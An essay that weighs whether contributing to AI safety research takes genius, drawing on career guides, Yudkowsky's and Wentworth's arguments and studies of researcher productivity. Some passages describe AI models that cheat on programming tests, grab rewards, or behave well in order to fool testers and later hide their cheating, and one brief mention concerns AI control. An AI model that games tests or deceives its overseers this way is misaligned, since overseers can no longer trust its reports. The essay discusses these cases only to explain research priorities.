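# Do you need to be a genius to contribute to AI safety research?

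## What counts as a contribution, and what is meant by genius

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes technical research on the systems themselves and governance research on the laws, standards and company practices around them. People considering the field soon ask whether they are clever enough. Some are told that competent engineers, researchers and support staff make valuable contributions, while others are told that progress depends on a few people of rare ability and that everyone else makes little difference.

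Some newcomers decide before they start that they aren't smart enough to contribute to the research. In the forum thread *What can people not smart technical enough for AI research*, one contributor proposes helping young geniuses instead, for example by easing the burden of school. This contributor had already accepted that someone else must do the decisive work. Whether that is true depends on which work a person has in mind and what they mean by "genius", and people who argue about it often specify neither.

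### Alignment and the two kinds of technical work

Much of the argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In its career review *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says the problem is harder because a solution must also leave the system useful enough to compete with less safe rivals and keep working as systems improve. The organisation estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

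Empirical work means experiments on existing AI models. Rohin Shah, who heads the artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, described a typical case in a June 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to give medical advice. The basic method is to have people rate answers as good or bad, then train the model towards the good ones. But an answer can be bad for so many reasons that a model may struggle to learn from a single good-or-bad rating. For Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, researchers had raters judge whether an answer broke one particular rule, such as the rule against medical advice, and trained a separate model to predict those judgements. Researchers can use such a model to train the chatbot, or to block answers that break the rule once the chatbot is in use. Writing the rule, collecting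 the ratings, training the models and measuring whether the chatbot now breaks the rule less often all take skill, and the measurements show whether the work succeeded.

Theoretical work uses concepts and mathematics to study how people could make future AI systems safe. A well-known problem is "eliciting latent knowledge", which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen does not. The task is to find a training method that makes the AI report what it knows, even though the people training it would equally approve of an answer that merely matched the picture. A researcher proposes a method, tries to describe a situation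 in which it would reward the wrong kind of answer, and starts again. Xu summed up most of this work as "coming up with good properties for algorithms to have", checking whether algorithms have them, and looking for ones that do.

That description appears in Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Rogers-Smith warns that theorists easily get lost in research that does nothing for alignment, because they have little real-world feedback to show them when they have gone wrong. Theory therefore depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

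Experimental and theoretical research also require different preparation. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) tells newcomers that they can start deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics, and that coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. For theory, 80,000 Hours' rough test of fit is whether a person could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The claim that safety research demands exceptional ability is therefore more plausible for theory than for experiments.

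### The jobs

In *FAQ*, a page of advice for would-be alignment researchers, Shah (2021) sorted the jobs in technical research, and Rogers-Smith copied nearly all of Shah's list into the 2022 guide. The main division is between research leads and research contributors, whom Shah also called "research helpers". Leads add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, while contributors do so mainly by quickly and competently carrying out projects others have chosen.

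Research leads spend most of their week making judgements. They decide which experiment to run next, work out whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, and sometimes drop a project after months of work. Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, defines the lead as someone who "generates (and filters) research ideas and determines how to respond to results". Leads in theoretical research spend more time thinking and writing alone, and do very little programming. All leads need research taste and a strong knowledge of alignment, and those who run experiments also need to know machine learning well and program competently.

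In one week, a research contributor might code an experiment, start the training runs, find out why one of them failed and plot the results for the team. The job requires strong programming, usually strong machine learning engineering, and moderate research taste. Most of these jobs are empirical. In May 2022, Shah's list included only the Alignment Research Center for contributor jobs in theory. 80,000 Hours has since pointed to some theoretical jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and thinks most are in universities, where doctoral students fill them.

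Software engineers build the software that researchers use. They might write a framework for neural networks too large for a single graphics processor, or reorganise a codebase so that colleagues can set up experiments faster. Some of this work requires no knowledge of machine learning, but the engineer must already be good at software.

Governance researchers work on what governments and companies should require of AI developers. They might read a draft bill, talk to the officials who will have to apply it, and write a memo proposing a change. The work requires clear writing and knowledge of law, economics or political science, and 80,000 Hours adds that technical training often helps because most people in policy lack it. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) urged young effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most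 good it can with limited resources) to try technical work. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew that conclusion because governance had come to seem more tractable. tlevin now thought most of these people should try governance, except those with "outlier alignment research talent" or a very strong personal fit for something else.

Operations staff recruit, run the payroll, arrange visas and keep the budget. Managers meet researchers regularly, clear obstacles and decide who works on what. These jobs take organisation and skill with people, and a shortage of people to do them holds up everyone else. 80,000 Hours blames a lack of managers for the difficulty of getting a research job. Yet a shortage does not make entry easy. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is a first-person account by someone from outside research and policy. It is only one case, but after six months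 of determined effort the writer had promising leads and no confirmed contract.

The boundaries between the research jobs are loose. According to Shah's list, leads need some skill in execution and contributors must make some choices about direction. In 2022 DeepMind gave the two jobs separate titles and Anthropic did not. In small organisations, according to *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024), "researcher" means a blend of both. The training programme MATS uses its own terms, Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. Most leads have a doctorate, but it is not an absolute requirement. Shah's list includes ten people who, as of April 2022, had no doctorate but did a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding.

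The difference in value between the jobs is harder to judge. Rogers-Smith reports broad agreement that anyone able to set good, novel research agendas should do so, and calls that a high bar. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably have more impact in general, but that a person's fit for the role matters more than the role. Rogers-Smith goes further, saying that people who would be mediocre at technical work would probably do better to excel at something else, such as policy, security or support, because a small share of people accounts for a large share of the impact.

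In the 2023 interview, Rob Wiblin suggested to Shah that safety work was "a lot of slog" and unlike one person having a breakthrough in a basement. Shah agreed, and saw plenty of room for people to contribute. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, can use a great many people. It is much harder to produce new ideas about how to oversee models or understand their inner workings by adding staff, and Shah saw a shortage of people who could lead projects in those areas. When Wiblin interviewed Shah again in December 2025, the DeepMind team's greater need was for people to implement ideas it already had.

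### Three meanings of genius

Sometimes "genius" means very high general ability, the kind that shows in intelligence tests or mathematics olympiads. *The bar for contributing to AI safety is lower than you think* accepts that some baseline of intelligence is necessary, but argues that humility, a willingness to keep learning and an ability to understand other people's views can partly make up for having less of it. The post sets a low bar partly because it counts feedback on drafts and emotional support as contributions. A comment under it reports a survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists, who overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5 and underestimated how much it valued hard work and collaboration. The commenter thinks most people in the field consider intelligence necessary but insufficient, and wrongly suppose that their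 colleagues consider it enough. These are opinions about what makes a researcher useful, and the community could be wrong, but the finding should still matter to anyone put off by the field's reputation.

"Genius" can also mean someone with a record of celebrated achievement, such as Einstein or Newton. Under this definition, "breakthroughs come from geniuses" is true almost by definition, and the term doesn't help anyone choose among 22-year-old applicants, who have no such record yet.

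The pessimistic answer depends on a narrower meaning of "genius", which is a rare aptitude for AI safety in particular. Rogers-Smith gives Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as examples of people who set novel agendas, and tlevin's exception for outlier talent seems to refer to the same quality. High general ability does not guarantee this aptitude. A brilliant mathematician can spend years proving theorems that have no bearing on whether an AI system is safe. Others may be unable to recognise the aptitude in someone until that person has produced the work.

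### The case against the word

In *You don't need to be a genius to be in AI safety research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 May 2023, Claire Short criticises the notion of genius. Short argues that the term is vague, and that people who say they are looking for genius rarely say how they would measure it. In practice they judge from a conversation, where nerves, social anxiety or an unfamiliar way of talking can hide ability. Short thinks their judgement also favours people from privileged backgrounds, who went to a prestigious university or held the right fellowship, and men, because people in many countries more readily describe men as brilliant. An organisation that hires this way narrows its pool, and the people it passes over may conclude that they have nothing to offer. Short wants employers to look for curiosity, persistence, skill and the ability to collaborate.

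These are good arguments against using "genius" as a hiring criterion. They do not show that exceptional ability is unimportant, since a quality can matter a great deal and still be hard to detect fairly. Some of Short's alternatives, such as curiosity, are not much easier to measure.

To argue that ordinary contributions matter, Short names seven lesser-known scientists from the history of atomic physics whose ideas, some of them wrong, helped others such as Niels Bohr towards breakthroughs. Not all of this work came before Bohr's 1913 model. John Nicholson and Anton van den Broek, an amateur trained in law, published before it, but Edmund Stoner's paper came out in 1924 and helped Wolfgang Pauli arrive at the exclusion principle. The example supports the view that famous results rest on obscure ones, but it leaves open whether the obscure contributors would have made the breakthroughs without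 a Bohr or a Pauli.

A commenter wrote that the post would have been more convincing with specific examples of valuable AI safety research by people "far from being geniuses". Another reader thought this request a bit unfair, because it would be awkward to describe a working researcher that way. Short declined to name anyone, writing that any such judgment would be subjective and that incremental ideas have value even when they later prove wrong.

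Short's reluctance is understandable, and the reply is consistent with the rest of the post. But if nobody can say who is a genius, nobody can point to work by people who are not, and the claim in the post's title becomes as hard to test as the view it opposes. Another comment gave a different reason for optimism: so few people had worked on the problem that someone who isn't a genius might still find an easy idea that everyone had missed. That was a reasonable hope for a field of a few hundred people, but it becomes less reasonable as more people search.

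### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a competent but unexceptional person can contribute anything, how much that person contributes compared with the best researchers, and whether the field can solve its central problem without those researchers.

A competent person can contribute without being a genius, for example by building tools that let a team run twice as many useful experiments. This doesn't mean everyone would contribute on balance, since newcomers also take up mentors' time, and 80,000 Hours lists a real risk of doing harm among the drawbacks of the career.

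Comparing people with the best researchers requires evidence about how much output varies from person to person. If one researcher achieves as much as fifty others combined, the fifty still double the total, provided that their contributions add up and that they do not take time or money from that researcher. A large gap therefore does not make the smaller contributions worthless, though it is a reason to be careful about who gets scarce mentoring.

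Whether the field can solve alignment without exceptional people depends on the nature of the problem, not on how many useful engineers the field has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, is the best-known pessimist on this question. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* is similarly pessimistic. It covers only how to design an artificial general intelligence that does what humans would want, not governance, recruiting or fundraising, and it rates that design problem as so hard that raising human intelligence would be a better investment. But it also ranks stopping research into more capable AI above solving the technical core, and a campaign to stop that research would need lawyers, organisers and policy staff.

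## Arguments from the difficulty of the alignment problem

The argument that alignment needs rare people starts from the claim that humanity will get only one try at the part that matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of 43 points from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

In most engineering, people build something, watch it fail and fix it. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI powerful enough to kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to fix it. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help because some problems appear only in more capable ones. For example, an AI can't fool its testers by behaving well until it can work out that this would help it. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human science could solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thinks that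 people with a textbook from the future containing the simple methods that work could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without either, somebody has to recognise the right method before experience can confirm it, and he thinks a scientific education leaves most people unprepared to do that.

### The aptitude Yudkowsky is looking for

In items 38 to 41 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky criticises people in the field, arguing first that they cannot tell progress from noise. He thinks almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, because that gets them funded. He also thinks another billion dollars would mostly fund noise, because nobody would recognise real progress.

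Yudkowsky then says the core work needs people who notice lethal difficulties without having to be persuaded of them. He says he worked out the points on the list unprompted, and has little hope for anyone who waited to hear a persuasive argument first. He can't explain this ability or train others in it, though he suspects it is related to "security mindset", a computer-security term for the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. By this standard, a core researcher would have to be able to write the list from scratch, not just agree with it.

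Yudkowsky argues that fame in another field is poor evidence of this ability. In some fields, people can quickly tell whether a result is good, so they can agree on who is a genius. He doubts that such a person would do equally well without the quick feedback. The person also chose a field where talent is easy to see, perhaps over one where humanity needed it more, and probably lacks the special aptitude because almost everyone does. Yudkowsky concludes that funders can't pay celebrated geniuses $5 million each and expect great alignment work, because neither the geniuses nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

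Yudkowsky is thus not asking for an olympiad medal or a very high IQ. He does concede that "real high-powered talents" have a better chance of making a core contribution than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. He would have slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produces good work.

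The argument about fame is the most convincing of these, since it assumes only that skill at work with quick feedback may not carry over to work without it. The test of writing the list from scratch is much weaker. Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, so an excellent researcher might have written a rather different list, or spent the time on something else. He allows that some people may have had the knowledge but lacked the writing skill, though he doesn't expect so. His payment scheme also needs a judge who can recognise good work afterwards, which he has just said the field has no way of doing.

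Another reason so few people work on the problems Yudkowsky considers central may be that some capable people were discouraged. A researcher whom MIRI once supported wrote in a forum discussion that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that its whole line of research was doomed. Yudkowsky himself seems to think that more people could do the work under other conditions. In item 43, he imagines surviving worlds in which half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. String theorists are very able, but there are far more of them than people who pass his test.

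### Why researchers might choose easy problems

Yudkowsky accuses researchers of picking problems they can appear to solve. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to explain how a field of mostly sincere people could end up doing that. He compares the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

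Two of his imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond and the tampered camera. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. His results are easy to see, though it is hard to measure whether they help humanity survive. After this happens enough times, most people in the field are like Bob.

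Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI hears from two safety thinkers. One's view rules out racing, while the other's might, on a loose reading, permit it. The executive adopts the second view as company policy.

A third newcomer, Carol, also works on the diamond problem. She realises that a thief who tampers with the sensors also ruins the feedback that researchers would use to find and correct their mistakes. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. Wentworth calls this "flinching away". Carol justifies her choice afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful marginal progress or that future AIs will handle the hard part.

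Wentworth blames recruitment. He says most newcomers have come through effective altruism clubs at universities, which attract fairly typical science and engineering students who lack the skill to start making progress on the hard problems. He puts the necessary skill at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", a researcher who has finished a doctorate in physics. He doesn't require the doctorate itself, and has only an undergraduate degree.

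In the discussion under the post, he wrote that raw intelligence is necessary, but that he chose physicists mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. People usually start making progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they have already studied, then using the tools that worked there. He thinks self-study could in principle supply most of that knowledge, if the person stays motivated. This standard would exclude most applicants to the field, but a great many physicists meet it, and not all of them are considered geniuses.

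### What the critics said

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. One of his references is a post by Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explaining why most current research proposals miss what Soares considers a hard part of the problem. Soares expects a system's abilities to generalise suddenly and widely at some point, while its alignment fails to generalise equally well. Anyone who doubts this has less reason to worry about Bob. Wentworth says that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The model can therefore explain why a field drifts towards tractable work, but it is not evidence that the work is useless.

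A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* made much the same complaint, saying that a lot of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is people sensibly prioritising problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said that Wentworth gets the technical background of MATS participants wrong, but gave no figures. The reviewer agreed with him that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

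Other critics disputed the examples. One thought Wentworth far too confident that Alice had met a real barrier and that Bob had achieved nothing, because no proof rules out either line of research and people sometimes declare a problem intractable at the first difficulty. Another doubted that researchers flinch from difficulties as Carol does, because describing a new one wins them respect, but another participant insisted that they do. The dispute is hard to settle because a researcher who drops a problem after a few seconds' thought leaves very little evidence of it.

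Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, compared alignment work with the history of language models. For years, specialists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that did not touch the true nature of language, and many academics took little interest in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. Neural networks turned out to be the right approach. Work that looks superficial can therefore be the first step towards a solution, and experts can be bad at recognizing it. Wentworth replied that much current work would clearly become irrelevant once other parts of the problem changed. But he made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thought that if the field had about ten times as long as he expects, interpretability would be "plausibly on track" to handle the core problems.

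Much interpretability work is empirical, so people without advanced mathematics can do it. If the obstacle is time, then competent people who speed up the work are helping with the core problem, even by Wentworth's standards.

A commenter who had run talent searches in France raised a more practical objection to his proposal to recruit physicists, which was that people had already more or less tried it. OpenAI had brought in Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. The commenter thought Aaronson kept to familiar techniques and did not really help AI safety. The commenter had also organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, and had invited mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who later succeeded in the field were those who were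 motivated, reasoned carefully, had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and were willing to post their work online, rather than the top students.

This evidence is weak, since Aaronson is one person and the commenter conceded that the students may have been too young. Another participant pointed out that Wentworth had met physicists who wanted to do alignment research and had the background for it. Still, the French experience fits Yudkowsky's doubts about bringing in celebrated talent better than it fits Wentworth's plan.

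Some people agree that the hard problems are hard but reject the physicist as the model for a researcher. One commenter thought the work requires good judgement without outside guidance, the creativity to form new concepts, and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before publishing on relativity. Another found the idea appealing but had never seen promising work of this kind from someone who was not "visibly quite smart". A third asked who would pay for it, arguing that a funder can't distinguish a researcher in their fourth year of productive confusion from one who is lost.

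### When even the ablest people are stuck

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, goes further than Wentworth. In a forum exchange, he argued that progress on alignment takes considerably more brainpower than progress towards AGI, largely because the feedback is worse. Developers can measure whether a model has improved at a task, but it is much harder to find out whether the model will keep pursuing the same goal as it becomes more intelligent. More money and staff also seem to speed up AI development, but he sees little or no such effect in alignment.

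Benson-Tilsen also argues from his own experience. He has worked on the problem for about ten years and considers himself very clever, but says he has been unable to get properly started, and that colleagues cleverer than he is seem to be failing too. He didn't expect this to sway others much. He also thinks researchers need more than intelligence, because they have to keep working on the problem through years of wrong preconceptions and bad ideas.

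He may be right, but the few talented people who have failed for a decade may instead share a mistaken approach, or need ideas that don't exist yet. The person he was debating argued that Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably needed more intelligence for their discoveries than engineers needed to help invent a decent steam engine or a rocket. Yet steam engines and rockets took more total labour, and in that sense were harder for society. The ability a problem demands of individuals is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for everyone together. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem at once. To the extent that it resembles building rockets, it will need many competent people.

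Benson-Tilsen recommends that those who want to try anyway invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI, work out the fundamental reason each one fails, and do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. A newcomer can start this week without anyone's permission. The exercise is probably a better test of aptitude for the theory than an IQ score, although it is hard to judge one's own refutations. He also tells readers that it is fine to find they are not suited to the work.

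### What follows if the problem allows retries

In the December 2025 interview, Rohin Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify his career, but that he has seen no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. Because developers now train models on tasks that last a week at most, he expects a badly trained model to learn to grab rewards within that period, a much narrower goal than taking over the world. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments show that dangerous goals are possible, but doesn't see how they make such goals nearly certain.

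In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Shah says alignment researchers can make progress by looking at what is going wrong in current models, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, perhaps a year ahead, and addressing it with "fairly normal ML research". This approach depends on AI improving fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, so that each generation gives some warning about the next. It also means that safety research closely resembles the research that makes AI more capable, so AI systems that can speed up one should be able to speed up the other. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks extra resources do almost nothing for alignment, would not expect AI that speeds up capabilities research to do the same for alignment research.

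Suppose a team discovers that its model cheats on programming tests. If Shah is right, the engineers can change the training, then measure the cheating again in this model and the next. If a fix fails, the team will see that in the measurements and can try another. Good engineers can do most of this, and ten teams will find more fixes than one. If Yudkowsky is right, the fix may teach a later, more capable model to hide its cheating, and the measurements will look fine until it is too late to try again. Somebody has to foresee this problem, because nobody will be able to observe it in time. Shah and Yudkowsky want different kinds of people to work on alignment largely because they disagree about whether we will be able to see our mistakes and survive them.

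The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Shah accepts that AI systems will eventually become powerful enough to take over, that safety methods will have to keep working after that, and that a misaligned system might behave well until then. He told Wiblin that aligning current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. A reader of the interview objected that he ought to be more worried, because if dangerous systems differ fundamentally from today's, today's research may not apply to them. Shah's team tries to prepare for problems between three months and five years ahead, and would consider slowing down or pausing if it were unprepared. He thinks it would be hubris to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence will bring.

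Ordinary research methods still leave room for unusual insight. Shah said the outside research that had helped Google DeepMind most was the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but this work gave it a clearer way to think about the task, in particular the distinction between models that developers can trust and models that they can't.

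Not everyone who expects a sharp break looks for a single exceptional mind. Geoffrey Irving, cofounder and chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reed (2026) that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Resolution is responding by betting on a range of neglected research directions. That is reasonable for people who think current methods may fail and don't know what will replace them, and it gives more researchers something to do than a search for the next Yudkowsky would.

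AI systems can now do some of the mathematics that once required exceptional people. People or software can check a proposed proof line by line once someone has stated the problem precisely. But nobody has stated the diamond problem in a form that researchers agree would settle the matter if solved. This suggests that theoretical alignment research probably now needs fewer people who are brilliant at finding proofs, though it still needs people who can tell which statements are worth proving just as much as before.

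## Studies of how much researchers differ in output

People who argue for recruiting only exceptional researchers often cite statistics as well as the nature of alignment. They say that research output follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. Wealth follows such a distribution. In 2010 the richest 1% of American households held about a third of the country's household wealth, whereas the tallest 1% of men make up barely more than 1% of the combined height of all men.

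A heavy tail in past results helps an employer only if someone could have predicted who would do best. Ex post performance is what people achieved, and ex ante performance is what anyone could have predicted of them beforehand. In a lottery, a few winners get nearly all the money ex post, but every ticket has the same chance ex ante, so choosing tickets carefully doesn't help.

### The 2021 review

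Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd looked for evidence on both kinds of performance in *How much does performance differ between people?*, which they describe as a shallow literature review. They counted almost anything as performance, from a day's sales to a lifetime's citations, including results partly outside the person's control. To compare datasets, they calculated the share of each total that came from the top 1%.

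| What they measured | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity, among companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, among scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 26% |
| Scientists' citations over a whole career | 7.2% |
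| Scientists' papers over a whole career | 4.0% |

In a model of physicists who had published for at least 20 years, a physicist at the 99th percentile gets 7.5 times the median number of citations and writes 3.8 times the median number of papers. These figures leave out everyone who quit early.

Daniel and Todd give the top 1% of cooks and people in similar jobs 3.7% of total output, almost the same as the top 1% of scientists' share of papers. The figure for cooks looks about twice as high as it should be. Elsewhere in the review, they put the 99th-percentile worker in these jobs at 1.7 times the median and the best in 10,000 at 2.2 times, which would give the top 1% a little under 2% of the total. Scientists therefore seem to differ clearly more than cooks do, but far less than startup founders do.

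The best evidence on predicting researchers' output also came from science. Among competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each extra point scored is associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later and 4.5% more citations. Past citations also predict future ones, but Daniel and Todd think it takes about 15 years of someone's career to estimate their personal contribution this way. A newcomer to AI safety has no such record. General mental ability predicts performance in ordinary jobs, though Daniel and Todd could not tell how strongly.

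This evidence doesn't settle how heavy the tail of expected (ex ante) output is. If output were the sum of intelligence and a large, heavy-tailed luck component, intelligence would predict output, but luck would still produce most of the top researchers. After the review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that extreme ex ante differences are widespread. They still guess that such differences are common in complex work with no upper limit on results, but they call this debatable.

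In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd writes that differences in productivity can be really important, but that people often oversell them. They can be important because abilities sometimes multiply. If a project has ten steps and fails when any one goes wrong, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 35% of such projects, while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 90%. People oversell the differences when they treat past results as a forecast. Some of the top performers' lead comes from luck, or from popularity attracting more popularity. Todd expects differences predicted in advance to be heavy-tailed in some important fields, with a few people far ahead of the rest, but usually less so than past data suggest.

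Todd also says that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher. The physicists' citations suggest a smaller gain, since even in hindsight a physicist at the 90th percentile has only about 1.5 times as many citations as one at the 80th.

### Which jobs produce stars

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (*Cumulative Advantage*, 2016) studied why output has a heavier tail in some jobs than in others, meaning that more workers produce far more than is typical. They used 229 datasets with 633,876 observations of about 625,000 people in research, entertainment, politics, sports, sales, manufacturing and other fields. Tails were heavier where workers had more autonomy, where past output made further output easier, and where a few producers could dominate, and lighter where output had a low ceiling.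 Output in complex jobs was more likely to follow a power law, which has an especially heavy tail.

Their explanation is cumulative advantage, where small early differences compound. In American football, a receiver who catches a lot of passes gets thrown more, so he catches still more without getting any faster. An academic who publishes early attracts productive collaborators, and an editor may look more kindly on the next paper.

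These findings are associations between features of jobs and how results are distributed. Aguinis and colleagues counted results rather than measuring how well people worked. Other psychologists who measured behaviour concluded that performance follows a bell curve. Daniel and Todd gave this literature little weight because they doubted its statistical methods and thought its general conclusion, that the distribution depends on the job, was obvious.

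This research is still a useful guide to the jobs in AI safety. A research lead has a lot of autonomy and does complex work, and there is no obvious limit to how much a good idea could be worth. A research contributor has less freedom, so the best contributors probably stand out less from their colleagues. Someone who runs the payroll can't do much better than paying everyone correctly and on time.

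### Luck, ability and citations

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They studied 2,887 physicists in most detail and counted the citations each paper received within ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the order they published their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper, while John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

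Sinatra and colleagues then modelled a paper's citations as Q × p. The factor p is luck, which is drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout a career. They had first tried a model without Q, in which scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote, but rejected it because it could not explain why scientists who wrote the most-cited papers also tended to be well cited for their other papers.

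On a logarithmic scale, they estimate a variance of 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between individual papers. Over a whole career luck partly averages out, and Q and the number of papers matter much more. But Q varies only moderately. Daniel and Todd calculate that if everyone wrote the same number of papers, the 1% of scientists with the highest Q would get 3.1% of the expected citations. An employer who could measure applicants' Q would therefore find that they differed much less in Q than they eventually would in citations.

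It is also unclear how far Q measures ability. A prestigious university or a wide circle of collaborators could raise someone's citations year after year, and the model would count the effect as part of Q. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, estimated a correlation of only 0.19 between having one of the top 25 Q values and winning a Nobel Prize, and suggested that Q may reflect skill at marketing. That correlation understates how well Q predicts Nobel Prizes, since Simkin estimated that five of those 25 scientists were laureates, while 25 chosen at random would have included about 0.2 on average. But fame may help a scientist win both citations and prizes.

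Simkin has a better argument in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021). Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists. A paper that gets a few citations early then collects more, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Simkin simulated an improved model of this copying and got results similar to those that had led Sinatra and colleagues to introduce Q. Research funding can accumulate in the same way. In one study, applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed it.

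Citation counts are likely to exaggerate differences in ability. If two teams publish papers of nearly equal quality on the same question, later authors may cite only the better-known one, which could end up with far more citations.

Software development is closer to what many research contributors do. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured success by how many other software packages came to depend on a programmer's work. The timing of a programmer's biggest hit was again close to random. Some people reliably had more impact than others, but in the main analysis a stable personal factor explained only about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and momentum that faded explained the rest. This estimate is uncertain, because other ways of handling gaps in the data put the personal factor's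 share at a third, or at all of it. Ibrahim and Zaki found no detectable change in this pattern after the release of ChatGPT, but they could not rule out a moderate one, and their data stop in September 2025.

### Whether advances rest on ordinary scientists

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists turned this into the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that top research depends on a large amount of middling research. The rival "Newton hypothesis" holds that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists.

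Jonathan and Stephen Cole studied physics papers in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They found that even fairly minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists, and concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. If Ortega were right, they reasoned, highly cited and moderately cited papers would refer to middling work equally often. Instead, the most-cited papers referred more often to other highly cited papers. The 2003 papers might have cited work just because it was already famous, so the researchers reran the test using only references to papers from 2002, which had had little time to become famous. The results barely changed.

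The citation studies don't support a claim as strong as "Most science does not matter", which is how Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of this debate, restates the pessimistic view. Bornmann and colleagues found that a notable share of the references in top papers were to medium-impact work, and they say nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. The contrast between top papers and the rest was also much smaller in the physical sciences, a group that includes computer science, than in the life and health sciences.

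Reference lists also omit much of what ordinary contributors do. A physicist rarely cites the technician who kept the apparatus working, and an AI researcher may not cite the engineer who made an experiment run in a day instead of a week. The studies are evidence that influential papers draw their ideas disproportionately from other influential papers, but much weaker evidence that a laboratory could do without its average staff.

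Nobody seems to have measured how much output varies among AI safety researchers. Measuring it would require a way to estimate how much a piece of work reduces risk from AI, and citations are a poor substitute in a field that, according to Yudkowsky, cannot recognise progress. The figures from physics are a reasonable first guess for empirical safety work, where researchers also publish many papers. They are less useful for theory, where one correct idea might be worth more than everything else.

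### A worked example

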